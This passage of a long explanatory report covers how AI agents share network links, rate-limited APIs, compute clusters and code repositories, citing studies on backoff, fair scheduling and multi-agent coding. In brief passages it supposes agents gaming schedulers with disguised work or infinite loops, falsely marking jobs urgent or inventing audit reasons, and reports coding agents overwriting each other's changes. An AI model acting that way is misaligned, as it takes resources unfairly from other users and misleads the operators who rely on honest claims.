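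Philip and colleagues describe a Google test in which one BBR connection competed with one CUBIC connection and took 40% of the link, less than an equal share. Other researchers then repeated the test with 16 CUBIC connections. BBR still took 40%, which left each CUBIC connection with less than 4%. Jain's fairness index, which is 1 when all shares are equal, fell from 0.96 to about 0.32. The test with one CUBIC connection was therefore a poor guide to how BBR would share a link with many.

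Google changed BBR in response, but the newer versions don't share evenly with CUBIC either. *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025) compares all three versions on a wireless link. The first version often exceeded 7.5 megabits per second while CUBIC struggled to reach 5. The second responded to losses not caused by congestion and sometimes fell below 2 megabits per second. The third alternated with CUBIC, one surging while the other collapsed. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025) likewise finds that the second version may get too little bandwidth and the third takes too much.

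The outcome also depends on the setting. *Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet* (2026) reports that on Starlink's satellite service, BBRv3 was less aggressive than the first two versions when downloading and took close to an equal share when uploading. The advantage can even shift to CUBIC, which took 60% to 75% of the link from a modified version of BBRv3 in tests for *2BRobust* (2026), where the sending computers were short of processor time.

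A router can also arbitrate by dividing the link among senders. *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks* (Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel, 2025) found that BBRv3 and CUBIC shared a home Wi-Fi link much more fairly when the router managed its queue, especially with FQ-CoDel. FQ-CoDel keeps separate queues for different connections and serves them in turn, so a sender that floods the router mostly delays its own packets.

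### A protocol designed to yield

It rarely matters if a software update takes an extra hour, but a video call can become useless if its packets are a fifth of a second late. In 2012 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, published an experimental protocol for traffic that can wait, called LEDBAT (Low Extra Delay Background Transport). BitTorrent, a file-sharing program, already used a version of it.

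LEDBAT yields by responding to delay, which normally rises before packets are lost. The sender marks each packet with the time it left, and the receiver reports how long the packet took to arrive. LEDBAT uses the shortest recent time as its estimate of the delay without a queue, and counts anything above that as queueing delay. The sender speeds up while the queueing delay is below a target of at most 100 milliseconds, and slows down in proportion when it is above. CUBIC and similar methods keep speeding up until the queue overflows. If the queue is long enough, the delay passes LEDBAT's target well before that, and LEDBAT backs off until the other traffic has finished.

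A LEDBAT sender needs no information about who its peers are or how urgent their work is. The method fails when the router's queue is too short to cause 100 milliseconds of delay, because the sender then has no early warning of congestion and competes much like an ordinary sender until packets are lost.

LEDBAT senders can also starve each other. Suppose packets take 20 milliseconds to cross an empty link, and one LEDBAT sender is keeping the queue at its 100-millisecond target. A second sender joins and never measures a delay below 120 milliseconds. It treats 120 as the empty link's delay, adds its own 100-millisecond target, and aims for 220. The first sender then measures 200 milliseconds of queueing, twice its target, and keeps slowing down, possibly until it has almost no bandwidth. A later revision, LEDBAT++, makes senders slow down periodically so that the queue can empty and each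 sender can measure the link's delay again.

Other methods yield more than their designers wanted. According to Philip and colleagues, a 1994 method called Vegas kept delays low and shared well with copies of itself, but engineers abandoned it because it got so little of any link it shared with standard TCP. Such a small share might be acceptable for an update running in the background, but Vegas was meant for ordinary traffic. *TCP ROCCET* (2025) describes a version of CUBIC that responds to delay and has some of the same trouble. It always got less than 30% of the link when competing with BBRv3.

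### Equal flows and unequal users

Chiu and Jain's argument is about equalising the rates of flows, where a flow is one stream of data between two programs. The engineer Bob Briscoe objected in *Flow Rate Fairness: Dismantling a Religion* (2007) that this is the wrong thing to equalise, because people and organisations, not flows, pay for the network and benefit from it, and they can open as many flows as they like.

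Suppose two users share the 100-unit link, and one opens a single flow while the other opens four. Each flow gets 20 units, so Jain's index across flows is 1, the maximum. But the users get 20 and 80 units, so the index across users is 0.735, the same as it was for A and B at the start. The second user gets the larger share without breaking any rule, since each of the four flows halves its rate when it should.

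Briscoe also objected that equal rates don't account for how long each user sends. Someone who sends all day uses far more capacity than someone who sends for a minute, even if their rates are equal whenever both are active. He proposed holding users responsible for the congestion they cause. A gigabyte sent while the link is dropping 1% of packets would count as 10 megabytes, and a gigabyte sent when the link has room to spare would count as nothing. Users would then have a reason to send large files at quiet times, which LEDBAT is also designed to do.

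In *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic* (2008), Sally Floyd and Mark Allman replied that roughly equal flow rates are still a useful goal for ordinary traffic, because senders can achieve them without pricing, accounts or agreements between networks. They accepted that other mechanisms could be useful additions. This is a good defence of the rule as a simple default, but it doesn't address the objection that a user can gain by opening more flows.

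*Prudentia* (Philip, Athapathu and colleagues, 2024) measured how pairs of popular services share connections of 8 and 50 megabits per second. A service's fair share was half the link, or more if the other service couldn't use its half. The service that lost out got 72% of its fair share on average.

Mega, a file-sharing service that downloads through up to five flows at once, harmed competing services the most. A download from Microsoft's OneDrive got only 16% of its fair share when competing with Mega on the faster connection. But the number of flows explained only part of the results. Netflix's flows, up to four at once, crowded out other services on the slow connection but not on the fast one, where Netflix didn't need the extra capacity. Vimeo used two flows and did no harm on either connection. YouTube uses BBR, as Mega appears to, yet its competitors got 117% of their fair share on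 average on the slow connection, probably because YouTube readily lowers its video quality when the link is busy.

The researchers did not assume ill will. Most of the operators they spoke to were surprised by the results. Many had already tested their congestion control for fairness, but not their whole service.

In the later proposal for safety audits, Philip and colleagues concede that engineers still disagree about what a fair result would be. Some want equal shares of the busiest link, while others would give less to a connection that crosses many links, because it uses more of the network. Partly for this reason, the IETF's working group on congestion control has argued for a lower standard, accepting a new method if tests show that it doesn't starve other traffic. Under another proposal, a new method is acceptable if it does no more harm than existing ones. A well-behaved method could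 still pass both tests even if a service then runs it five times in parallel.

If a shared resource is divided equally among AI agents, a principal who runs many of them could gain, like the user with four flows. Mega's example shows that a service may open extra flows and crowd out others, although the researchers measured file transfers and video, not AI agents. The results also suggest that counting a principal's agents would not reliably measure how much the principal takes, since some agents might need very little.

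Counting by principal requires an arbiter that can identify which agents have the same principal. CAKE, another of the queue-management programs that Shrestha and colleagues tested, can divide a home connection first between devices and then between each device's flows. A user with four flows on one laptop then gets no more than a user with one flow, but a user with four laptops still gets a larger share, because the router can identify devices but not their owners.

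## AI agents sharing a rate-limited API or a compute queue

An online service that limits requests is an arbiter because it accepts or refuses each one. But it usually has no information about which request matters most or how many more are coming, so each agent must still decide how much to request and when to retry after a refusal. Much of the trouble comes from many agents deciding when to retry in the same way.

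### How a service refuses

*Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines status code 429, "Too Many Requests", the web's standard response to a client that exceeds a rate limit. The response can include a Retry-After header, which says how long to wait. In the paper's example, a site allows each logged-in user 50 requests per hour and tells a user who has sent too many to wait 3,600 seconds. Servers don't have to send a 429. Answering a flood of requests uses resources, so an overloaded server may drop connections instead, and an agent then can't tell a rate limit from a broken network.

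The standard also lets the server decide who counts as a user. If a service counts requests by API key, the credential a customer's programs present, then all the agents a company runs on one key share one limit. An agent that sends too many requests uses up the others' allowance, and they may find out only when the service refuses their requests. A draft standard, *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), would let servers announce their quotas and current limits, so that clients could slow down before being refused.

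Many services enforce their limits with a token bucket. Each token is a permit to send one request, not a unit of text as in language models. The bucket gains permits at a steady rate up to a maximum. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (Farkiani, Liu and Crowley, 2026) tested a bucket that held 100 permits and gained 80 per minute. A full bucket could admit 100 requests at once and then one every 0.75 seconds, for a total of 500 in the first five minutes.

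Refused requests can also use up capacity. OpenAI, for example, counts them towards the limit, so an agent that retries too soon may delay its peers without getting anything itself.

### Ten clients that return together

Suppose a server can take one request every tenth of a second and refuses any others that arrive in the same tenth. If ten clients send a request at the same moment, the server takes one and refuses nine.

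Ten clients call a server at once, and it accepts one and refuses nine. If each refused client waits exactly one second before retrying, then two, then four, doubling each time, all nine return together after one second. The server again accepts one. The other eight return at three seconds, seven return at seven seconds, and so on. The last client gets in after 511 seconds, or about eight and a half minutes, although the server could have served all ten in one second. By then the server has refused 45 requests and has been idle nearly all the time.

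If each refused client instead waits a random time of up to one second, the nine clients are choosing among ten slots. On average, about six of them get in during the first second of retries, instead of one. The remaining three choose among the 20 slots in the next two seconds and have roughly an 85% chance of all choosing different ones. All ten clients are usually finished within about three seconds.

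Engineers call this random variation jitter. Marc Brooker of Amazon Web Services (AWS) made the case for it in 2015 with a simulation of clients competing to update shared data, where an update failed if another client had changed the data first. *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (Pan, 2026) recounts that doubling the wait without jitter barely reduced contention, because clients still returned in clusters, only further apart. Brooker left that version out of the comparison charts because it did so badly.

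The simulation compared three kinds of jitter:

- Full jitter works like Ethernet's backoff, picking any time up to a maximum that doubles after each failure.
- Equal jitter always waits half the maximum, then adds a random part of the other half.
- Decorrelated jitter picks a time between a fixed minimum and three times the client's previous wait.

Pan reports that full jitter did best on server load and completion time combined. *Three problems people might mean by "jitter"* (Patino, 2026) reports that full and equal jitter needed similar numbers of calls, and decorrelated jitter needed somewhat more. Patino prefers equal jitter for a strict quota because full jitter sometimes retries almost immediately, before the quota can have recovered.

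A small amount of jitter may not spread clients out enough. Google's *Error handling, rate limiting, and quota management*, guidance for applications and AI agents that use one of its services, suggests a wait that starts at one second and doubles with each retry, plus a random extra of up to one second, capped at 32 seconds in total. Before the fifth retry, every client waits between 16 and 17 seconds, whereas full jitter would spread the waits between zero and 16 seconds. From the sixth retry onwards, the doubled wait alone reaches the cap, so every client waits exactly 32 seconds. Their earlier random waits keep them slightly apart, but they stop spreading out.

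A Retry-After header can also synchronize retries. If 80 clients are told to wait 30 seconds and all wait exactly that long, they retry at once. Pan recommends treating the header's time as a minimum and adding a random delay.

Even random delays fail if the clients draw the same random numbers. Patino describes a bug report about Polly, a library that adds retries to programs. When many retries started at once, their random number generators began from the same seed and produced identical delays. A developer who launches a hundred copies of an agent needs to check that the copies' delays differ, and should also vary their start times, since their first requests can collide too.

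### When waiting doesn't reduce the load

According to Brooker's *What is Backoff For?* (2022), jitter helps with a short spike, such as the first minute after an outage, because it moves some requests to a time when the server can handle them. In a longer overload, jitter helps only if it reduces the total amount of work.

Whether backing off reduces the load depends on the clients. A worker that waits for each answer before sending its next request sends fewer requests when it backs off. But if a million people each visit a website once a day, delaying one person's retry doesn't stop the next person from arriving. An agent that works one step at a time is like the worker. A program that launches new agents on a schedule, whether or not earlier ones have finished, is more like the website's visitors.

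Retries can also multiply across layers. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a request that passes through five layers of services, each of which tries up to three times. If the database at the end starts to fail under load, one request can become 3⁵, or 243, queries. An agent can accidentally cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If its client library tries three times, the tool that uses the library tries three times, and the language model calls the tool three times, the service may receive 27 requests.

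A client that always retries three times sends four times as many requests when everything fails. One way to limit this extra load is a token bucket for retries. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) simulates a version in which each success adds a tenth of a permit and each retry uses a whole one. A client can retry freely when failures are rare, but when they are common it soon runs out of permits, so its retries add little to the load.

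This method is weak because each client keeps its own count. When Brooker divided the same traffic among 1,000 clients instead of 10 or 100, each sent too few requests to use up its initial permits, so the clients behaved much like ones with no retry budget. Short-lived agents would have the same problem, because each new one starts with a full set of permits. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends adding a shared limit on retries across all the agents running at once, and refusing further retries when that limit is reached.

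### Clients that estimate the load

Backoff responds to a client's own failures on one request and usually resets for the next. Farkiani and colleagues wanted clients to retain what earlier requests had shown about the load. They assumed that the clients shared a quota, had equal priority and received only success or a 429 error as feedback from the service.

In the first method, each client keeps its own token bucket and waits for a permit before sending. A successful request raises the client's permit rate by about 20%, while a refused one halves the rate and empties the bucket. Clients don't communicate with each other.

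The second method adds a server that is separate from the rate-limited service. Clients report to it how many requests they have sent and whether any were refused, and the server sends back totals so that each client can compare itself with the average. After a refusal, a client halves its rate if it has been sending less than half the average, and otherwise cuts it to a third. When things are quiet, clients well below the average also raise their rates faster.

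The researchers compared both methods with ordinary exponential backoff, which already used random waits, and with backoff plus a fixed limit on requests per minute. The table shows the results relative to ordinary backoff when clients sent 800 requests, about 500 of which could get through in the first five minutes. The group of 27 clients came from a real website's log, and the other two groups were synthetic.

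| Clients | Method | 429 errors | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fixed limit | −26.4% | +7.9% |
| 5 | Own bucket | −70.3% | +13.2% |
| 5 | Own bucket and shared reports | −97.3% | +19.8% |
| 27 | Fixed limit | −62.7% | +25.5% |
| 27 | Own bucket | −70.1% | +21.3% |
| 27 | Own bucket and shared reports | −93.2% | +27.6% |
| 100 | Fixed limit | −19.3% | +10.3% |
| 100 | Own bucket | −90.5% | +23.1% |
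| 100 | Own bucket and shared reports | −91.7% | +11.7% |

The largest reduction, 97.3%, therefore needed shared reports, but clients that learned only from their own results still avoided most refusals. The ranking also depended on the load. With 100 clients and only 500 requests, the fixed limit did best. It cut errors by 99.4% but made the run 30.4% longer.

Whether fewer errors are worth a longer run depends on how much harm a refused request does. Farkiani and colleagues judge that they are, and also report that their methods shortened service time. But they measured service time from a request's first attempt, leaving out the time it waited in the client's own queue, which also matters to a user waiting for the answer.

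The study didn't report how evenly the clients shared the quota. In the first method, clients mostly raise and lower their rates by multiplying, and Chiu and Jain showed that senders who start with unequal rates stay unequal when they do this. The second method pushes clients towards the average, but only if they follow the rules and report honestly. An agent that ignored the reports could take what the others gave up.

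### A scheduler for coding agents

On 15 April 2026, the developers of HiveMind, a scheduler for language-model agents, started 11 Claude Code agents at once on a single API key. Three failed, two when their connections were reset and one after a server error. Each of the three had used about 45,000 tokens by then. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HIVEMIND*, believe that all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

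A failed request can disrupt an agent much more than it disrupts an ordinary program. A coding session may involve dozens of calls, each depending on the previous answer, and an agent that stops partway can leave half-edited files behind.

HiveMind runs on the developer's machine between the agents and the service, so the agents need no changes. It limits how many requests are in progress and pauses requests when the service reports that little quota is left. Like a computer sending data over the internet, it raises this limit slowly and halves it after an error or when responses become slow. If at least half of recent requests fail, it refuses all requests for ten seconds and then lets one through as a test. When an agent uses up its budget of language-model tokens, HiveMind saves the agent's state and stops it.

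When requests have to wait, higher-priority tasks go first. Among tasks of equal priority, the one with the lowest expected token use goes first, and any remaining ties are broken by arrival order. This gets many short tasks done quickly, but a steady supply of them could keep a long one waiting indefinitely.

HiveMind also retries failed requests itself, so the agent gets a slow answer instead of an error. Retrying mattered most in a simulation of the original incident. Seven of 11 agents died with retries turned off, and nine died with only the limit on simultaneous requests turned on. None died with the full system on, but two had in the main evaluation, so differences of one or two deaths mean little.

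Across six simulated scenarios with 10 to 50 agents, between 73% and 100% of agents failed without HiveMind, and between 0% and 18% failed with it. These results overstate the benefit of coordination, because the simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying independently would do so at the same time and hit the limit again. Random delays would reduce that problem, so a fairer comparison would be with agents that each used full jitter.

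In another test, with two real models running locally, all the agents finished with or without HiveMind, because the model servers already queued requests. That test shows only that HiveMind adds little delay, under 3 milliseconds per request.

### Waiting without holding a place

An agent may also block others while it waits. During the San Francisco blackout, robotaxis occupied junctions while they waited for remote staff. A similar problem occurs when a company runs several customers' jobs through one account with a language-model provider. The company has a fixed number of worker slots, and a job often keeps its slot while it waits to retry. One customer's retries can then fill all the slots and delay customers who have sent very little.

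Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits*, built a program called Backpressure to prevent this. Before a job contacts the provider, it checks a record shared by all the workers. The check has three parts:

1. Does the whole company have enough of its quota left, in both requests and language-model tokens?
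2. Does this job's priority class have enough of its share left, or can it borrow what a higher class isn't using?
3. Has this customer already had its fair share within the class?

If any of these answers is unfavourable, the job gives up its slot and sets a timer. Backpressure adds no jitter to the timers. Jobs can return at the same time without causing problems because checking the record takes a few milliseconds and uses no quota.

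A job's token use is only an estimate until the reply arrives, so Backpressure corrects the record afterwards. When replies varied in length, this correction cut the share of requests the provider refused from 39% to 6%.

The researchers tested the program on a mock provider that allowed 60 requests per second. Six customers belonged to three priority classes, and those in the lowest class ran four times as many jobs at once as those in the highest. With ordinary retries, the lowest class got about four times as much service as the highest. With backpressure, the highest class completed 21.3 successful requests per second, the middle class 18.5 and the lowest 11.8, as intended. Refusals fell from 23.2% of requests to 4.1%. Jain's fairness index, calculated from the fraction of its entitlement each customer received, rose from 0.60 to 0.89. Total throughput fell by about 10%.

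Backpressure assumes that the limits are fixed and that nobody else uses the account. If its shared record becomes unreachable, jobs contact the provider without checking it first. At worst, they return to ordinary retries, because the provider still enforces its own limit.

### Queues for computing time

A job on a shared computing cluster may need many machines for hours, so rejecting it and requiring a retry would be wasteful. The cluster usually keeps waiting jobs in a queue instead, and a scheduler decides which one starts next.

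The simplest rule is first come, first served. Suppose a cluster has ten machines and a running job will use six of them for another four hours. The next job needs eight machines, so it waits. The job behind it needs four machines for three hours. Under strict arrival order, that job waits too, and four machines sit idle for four hours.

Backfill lets the smaller job start at once because it will finish before the larger one could start. This is similar to piggybacking at an all-way stop. If the smaller job needed five hours, the scheduler would hold it back because it would leave only six machines free when the larger job was due to start.

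To do this, the scheduler needs an estimate of how long each job will run, which the user supplies as a time limit. A job with a short limit is more likely to fit into a gap, but schedulers normally stop a job that reaches its limit, so understating the time is risky. An agent could use its records of earlier runs to set a limit with a modest margin.

Arrival order also favours whoever submits most. A user who queues a thousand jobs on Monday morning can keep everyone else waiting until Wednesday. Fair-share scheduling lowers the priority of users who have recently used a lot. In one formula, available in the widely used scheduler Slurm, the fair-share part of a user's priority is

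2^(−*U*/*S*),

where *S* is the share of the cluster that the user is entitled to and *U* is the share they have recently used. Someone entitled to half the cluster scores 0.5 after using exactly half of it, 0.71 after using a quarter, and 0.25 after using all of it. Older use counts for less and less, so a heavy user regains priority over time. Nobody has to yield deliberately, because the record of past use does it for them.

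### Sharing processors and memory at once

Equal shares are harder to define when jobs need different resources. Dominant Resource Fairness, a rule that Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed in 2011, identifies each user's dominant resource, which is the one they take the largest fraction of. It then tries to make that fraction the same for every user.

Suppose a cluster has 9 processors (CPUs) and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, which is 3/9 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is CPU. The scheduler repeatedly starts a task for the user with the smaller dominant share, and in this example A wins the first tie.

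| Task started | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | CPUs left | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/9 | 0 | 8 | 14 GB |
| B | 2/9 | 3/9 | 5 | 13 GB |
| A | 4/9 | 3/9 | 4 | 9 GB |
| B | 4/9 | 6/9 | 1 | 8 GB |
| A | 6/9 | 6/9 | 0 | 4 GB |

A runs three tasks and B runs two. A gets two thirds of the memory and B gets two thirds of the CPUs. If each had received half the cluster, A could have run only two tasks and B one.

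Algebra gives the same result. If A runs *x* tasks and B runs *y*, equal dominant shares require 2*x*/9 = *y*/3, so *y* = 2*x*/3. The CPU limit is *x* + 3*y* ≤ 9, which becomes 3*x* ≤ 9, so the largest allocation is *x* = 3 and *y* = 2.

The rule also discourages users from overstating their needs. In a cluster ten times as large, A would run 30 tasks and B 20. If A claimed to need 2 CPUs per task instead of 1, the scheduler would set aside CPUs that A didn't use, and A would run only about 22 tasks. But A could gain by posing as two users, who would together run about 41 tasks, while B would drop to about 14. Fair-share rules have this weakness, and so does giving each network flow an equal rate, because one user can open several flows.

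Users exploit rules like these. Ghodsi and colleagues reported that a Yahoo cluster had separate slots for two stages of a job, called map and reduce. One user noticed that map slots were in short supply and disguised map work as long reduce stages. Another large search company gave dedicated machines only to users who could guarantee to keep them busy, and some users added infinite loops to their code to make the machines look busy. An agent told to get its jobs through quickly could find such tricks on its own.

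Language-model services also have two resources to divide, requests and tokens. Kosorin and colleagues tested three customers sharing limits of 60 requests and 12,000 tokens per second. One sent requests of 800 tokens, and the other two sent requests of 80. Equal dominant shares would give the first customer about 7 requests per second and each of the others about 27. With ordinary retries, requests from all three got through at roughly similar rates, so the first customer got 1.76 times its fair share and the others about half of theirs. Backpressure, which uses Dominant Resource Fairness within each priority class, brought the first customer down to 0.99 of its fair share and the others up to about 0.80.

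The provider faces the same question inside its own servers, where one user's long prompts can delay everyone else's. The Virtual Token Counter, a scheduler that Ying Sheng and colleagues presented in 2024, keeps a running total of the tokens it has processed for each user and serves the waiting user with the lowest total. When a user returns after a break, the scheduler raises their total to the lowest among those already waiting. Otherwise, a user whose total fell behind during the break could hold up everyone else until it caught up.

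### Claims of urgency

These rules don't depend on how much harm a delay would cause. A scheduler could let agents mark their jobs as urgent, but if agents give up nothing by doing so, they will soon mark too many jobs as urgent for the label to be useful.

Suppose ten one-hour jobs arrive together at a server that runs one at a time, and two are urgent. If only those two are marked urgent, they wait half an hour on average and the others wait 5.5 hours. An agent that falsely marks its own job as urgent cuts its average wait from 5.5 hours to one, while the two urgent jobs each wait only half an hour longer on average. But every agent has the same incentive to lie, and if all ten jobs are marked urgent, the two that really are urgent wait 4.5 hours on average, as they would with no labels.

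An agent can also claim urgency without a label, by retrying its request repeatedly. The Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because they take up more of the server's time. The most persistent client may then be served before the one with the most urgent need.

A quota would give each user a few "urgent" labels per month. Nobody has to check whether a claim is true, because a user who wastes a label won't have it later. But a quota doesn't account for some users having more emergencies than others, and people with labels left at the end of the month are tempted to use them on work that isn't urgent. The quota also has to apply to principals rather than individual agents.

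A price could separate urgent jobs from the rest more flexibly. Suppose the label saves about 4.5 hours, and an hour's delay costs $20 for an urgent job and $1 for an ordinary one. The label is then worth about $90 for the urgent job and $4.50 for the ordinary one, so at any price in between, it is worth buying only for urgent jobs. OpenAI took the opposite approach in 2024, when it began charging half price for batches of requests that could wait up to a day. The drawback of pricing is that willingness to pay also depends on wealth. A company may pay to avoid a trivial delay while a student with a real deadline can't afford to.

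In an audit, an auditor checks a sample of claims afterwards. If a false claim saves 4.5 hours and the auditor checks one claim in ten, the penalty has to be worth more than 45 hours of delay to deter it. Audits work best when urgency leaves evidence, such as a deadline set in advance or a customer who was waiting. An agent can make the audit easier by recording its reason when it uses the label, though it can also make one up.

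Audits suit agents within one organisation, where someone can see the evidence and impose a penalty. Prices or quotas are easier to enforce among agents from different organisations.

A scheduler can also limit the damage from false claims. HiveMind sets a task's priority when someone submits it and always runs higher-priority tasks first, so enough tasks marked critical could block all the others. Kosorin and colleagues rejected strict priority for this reason. In their tests, the top class was entitled to half the quota and could borrow more only if other classes weren't using theirs. If too many jobs were marked top priority, they would mostly delay each other.

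### What operators ask of users

Schedulers can't prevent every inconvenience users cause each other, so cluster operators commonly ask users to test a script on a small job before submitting a thousand jobs, and to request roughly the memory and time they need. They also ask users to keep heavy work off the login machine, which everyone needs to reach the cluster, and to cancel jobs whose results they no longer want.

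They also ask users not to check on their jobs too often, because the scheduler has to answer every query. A person soon gets bored with checking, but an agent may keep going. An agent that checks a six-hour job every five seconds sends 4,320 queries, compared with 36 if it checks every ten minutes.

Google's API guidance similarly recommends storing documents instead of fetching them again, combining several requests into one, and asking only for the fields an application needs. Unlike backoff, these habits reduce the total amount of work, so they still help when an overload lasts.

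For jobs that repeat on a schedule, Amazon gives each machine its own delay, which stays the same every time. This spreads the load as random delays do, but any overload follows a regular pattern, so its cause is easier to find. Agents that run daily reports could do the same instead of all starting at midnight.

HiveMind's tests used simulated agents that made a fixed number of calls, and Backpressure's used synthetic jobs. These tests show how a scheduler can handle such demand, but not whether a language-model agent would reduce its own requests out of consideration for others. An operator can enforce the most important habits with limits, such as a maximum number of queued jobs and a minimum time between status checks, and tell the agent what the limits are.

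## Coding agents working in one repository

An agent can usually resend a refused API request unchanged, but a refused code change is harder to retry because another agent may have since rewritten the code it modifies.

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, usually managed with Git, a program that records every change. Each agent normally edits its own copy and then pushes its changes to the shared version. If two agents have changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and somebody has to decide what the combined lines should be. *ATM* (Huang, 2026) cites AgenticFlict, a dataset built by simulating more than 107,000 merges of changes proposed by AI coding agents. About 28% of the merges produced a conflict.

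Agents compete for tasks as well as files, and if two start on the same task, one of them wastes its work. They also compete to merge first, because the first to merge keeps its change as written and the others have to adapt theirs.

### One function and two requests

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Ansible, a program for managing servers. Ansible's isidentifier function checks whether text is a valid variable name. One programmer asks an agent to make the function reject non-ASCII characters, such as accented letters, and reserved words, such as "True". Another programmer asks a second agent to add an option for accepting names with dots, such as "foo.bar". Both agents have to edit the same few lines, although one function can do everything both programmers want.

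If the repository uses locks, the first agent locks the file and the second waits. When the first finishes, the second reads the new version and adds its option. Neither can overwrite the other's work, but the second may sit idle, and an agent that crashes may never release its lock. Two agents can also deadlock if each has locked a file that the other needs.

An advisory claim is a notice that an agent is working on a file. Other agents can see it but can still edit the file. The second agent might work on something else first, message the first agent about the dotted names, or go ahead anyway. In this example, the second agent's whole task lies inside the claimed function, so it could write its tests while it waits.

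Under optimistic concurrency, both agents edit their own copies straight away. When an agent submits its change, the system checks whether the file is still the version that the agent read. The system accepts the first change and rejects the second as stale, so the second agent has to read the new version and rework its change. Suppose each change takes 30 minutes, and adapting the second to the first takes another 10. With a lock, both changes are ready after 60 minutes, and the agents have done 60 minutes of work in total. With optimistic concurrency, both are ready after 40 minutes, but the agents have done 70 minutes of work.

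Mediratta and colleagues gave this pair of requests to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. When one agent started from the other's finished file, as it would with a lock, the result satisfied both programmers, whichever agent went first. When the agents worked at the same time and a program combined their changes afterwards, the result failed every time, even when each agent knew the other's request and could send messages. When neither agent knew about the other, each change passed its own tests, but none of three ways of combining the changes worked. Optimistic concurrency would therefore have required the second agent to redo its change, which the experiment didn't include.

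### Twenty agents and one lock

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, first used locks to coordinate its agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes agents of equal standing that used a shared file to see what the others were doing and claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before updating it. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, some failed while holding it, and others updated the file without locking it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

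In a fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports that more prompting didn't help. Cursor also gave the agents a tool for waiting until another agent had finished, but they rarely used it.

Optimistic concurrency was simpler and more robust. But the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went long periods without progress. Lin attributes this to the lack of hierarchy, since no agent was responsible for the hard parts. An agent can yield too much by leaving contested work to others, even if it never causes a conflict.

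Cursor then stopped giving its agents equal standing. Planner agents divided the project into tasks, and each worker agent carried out one task without talking to other workers. This let hundreds of workers run at once, and in about a week they wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser.

Cursor first made all work pass through a single integrator agent, which checked quality and resolved conflicts. With hundreds of workers, the integrator soon became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it and let workers merge their own changes. Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because under that rule a single mistake could hold up everyone, and many agents would try to fix it at once and interfere with each other's work.

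In January, Lin thought that workers could handle conflicts themselves. In July, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* revised that view. Workers that ran into a conflict tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Cursor now sends each conflict to an agent with no stake in either change. Unlike the old integrator, this agent handles only conflicts, so most work doesn't have to pass through it.

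Cursor tested the old and new systems by having each build a copy of SQLite, a widely used database program. With both running Grok 4.5, the old system had produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts when Cursor paused it, less than two hours in. The new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The most contested file in the old run was edited by 1,173 agents and had 7,771 conflicts, while the most contested file in the new run had 47 conflicts.

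The improvement can't be attributed to the neutral agent alone, because Cursor made many other changes at the same time. For example, a worker can now flag a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks new changes to it while another agent splits it up, so that later workers are less likely to need the same file. Agents also record design decisions in shared documents, because merging text can't settle a disagreement between two planners about how the program should work.

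### Sixteen agents and a folder of claims

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes how sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler without planners. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's checks forced the second to pick another. The agent then did the work, merged the others' changes into its own, pushed the result and deleted the file.

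The claims thus relied on optimistic concurrency. Git rejects a push from a copy that lacks the latest changes, so the second agent to claim a task found out that it was taken before starting work. An agent that finds out only after an hour of coding may have to redo all of it. Merge conflicts over the code were still frequent, but Carlini reports that the agents could resolve them.

This worked while there were hundreds of failing tests and each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one giant task. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have.

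Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the kernel failed to work, the bug had to involve the files compiled by the agents' compiler. Different agents now found different bugs in different files, so they no longer had to settle who should fix what. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code, and the project cost just under $20,000.

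Both companies' posts are developers' accounts of their own projects. They are good evidence of what went wrong, but neither reports a test that changed only the use of a lock or a claim to measure its effect.

### Recording what is finished

*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) did isolate it, though with simple simulated agents instead of language models. The agents picked tasks from a shared pool under three arrangements. In the first, they chose freely. In the second, an agent had to take a lease on a task, which is a claim that expires after a set time in case the agent crashes. In the third, agents also checked a shared record and skipped tasks that were already done. Sarkar's program, grite, stores the leases and the record inside Git, so it needs no central server. The table gives the results for 32 agents.

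| Arrangement | Completed work that repeated a teammate's task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Leases only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and shared record | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

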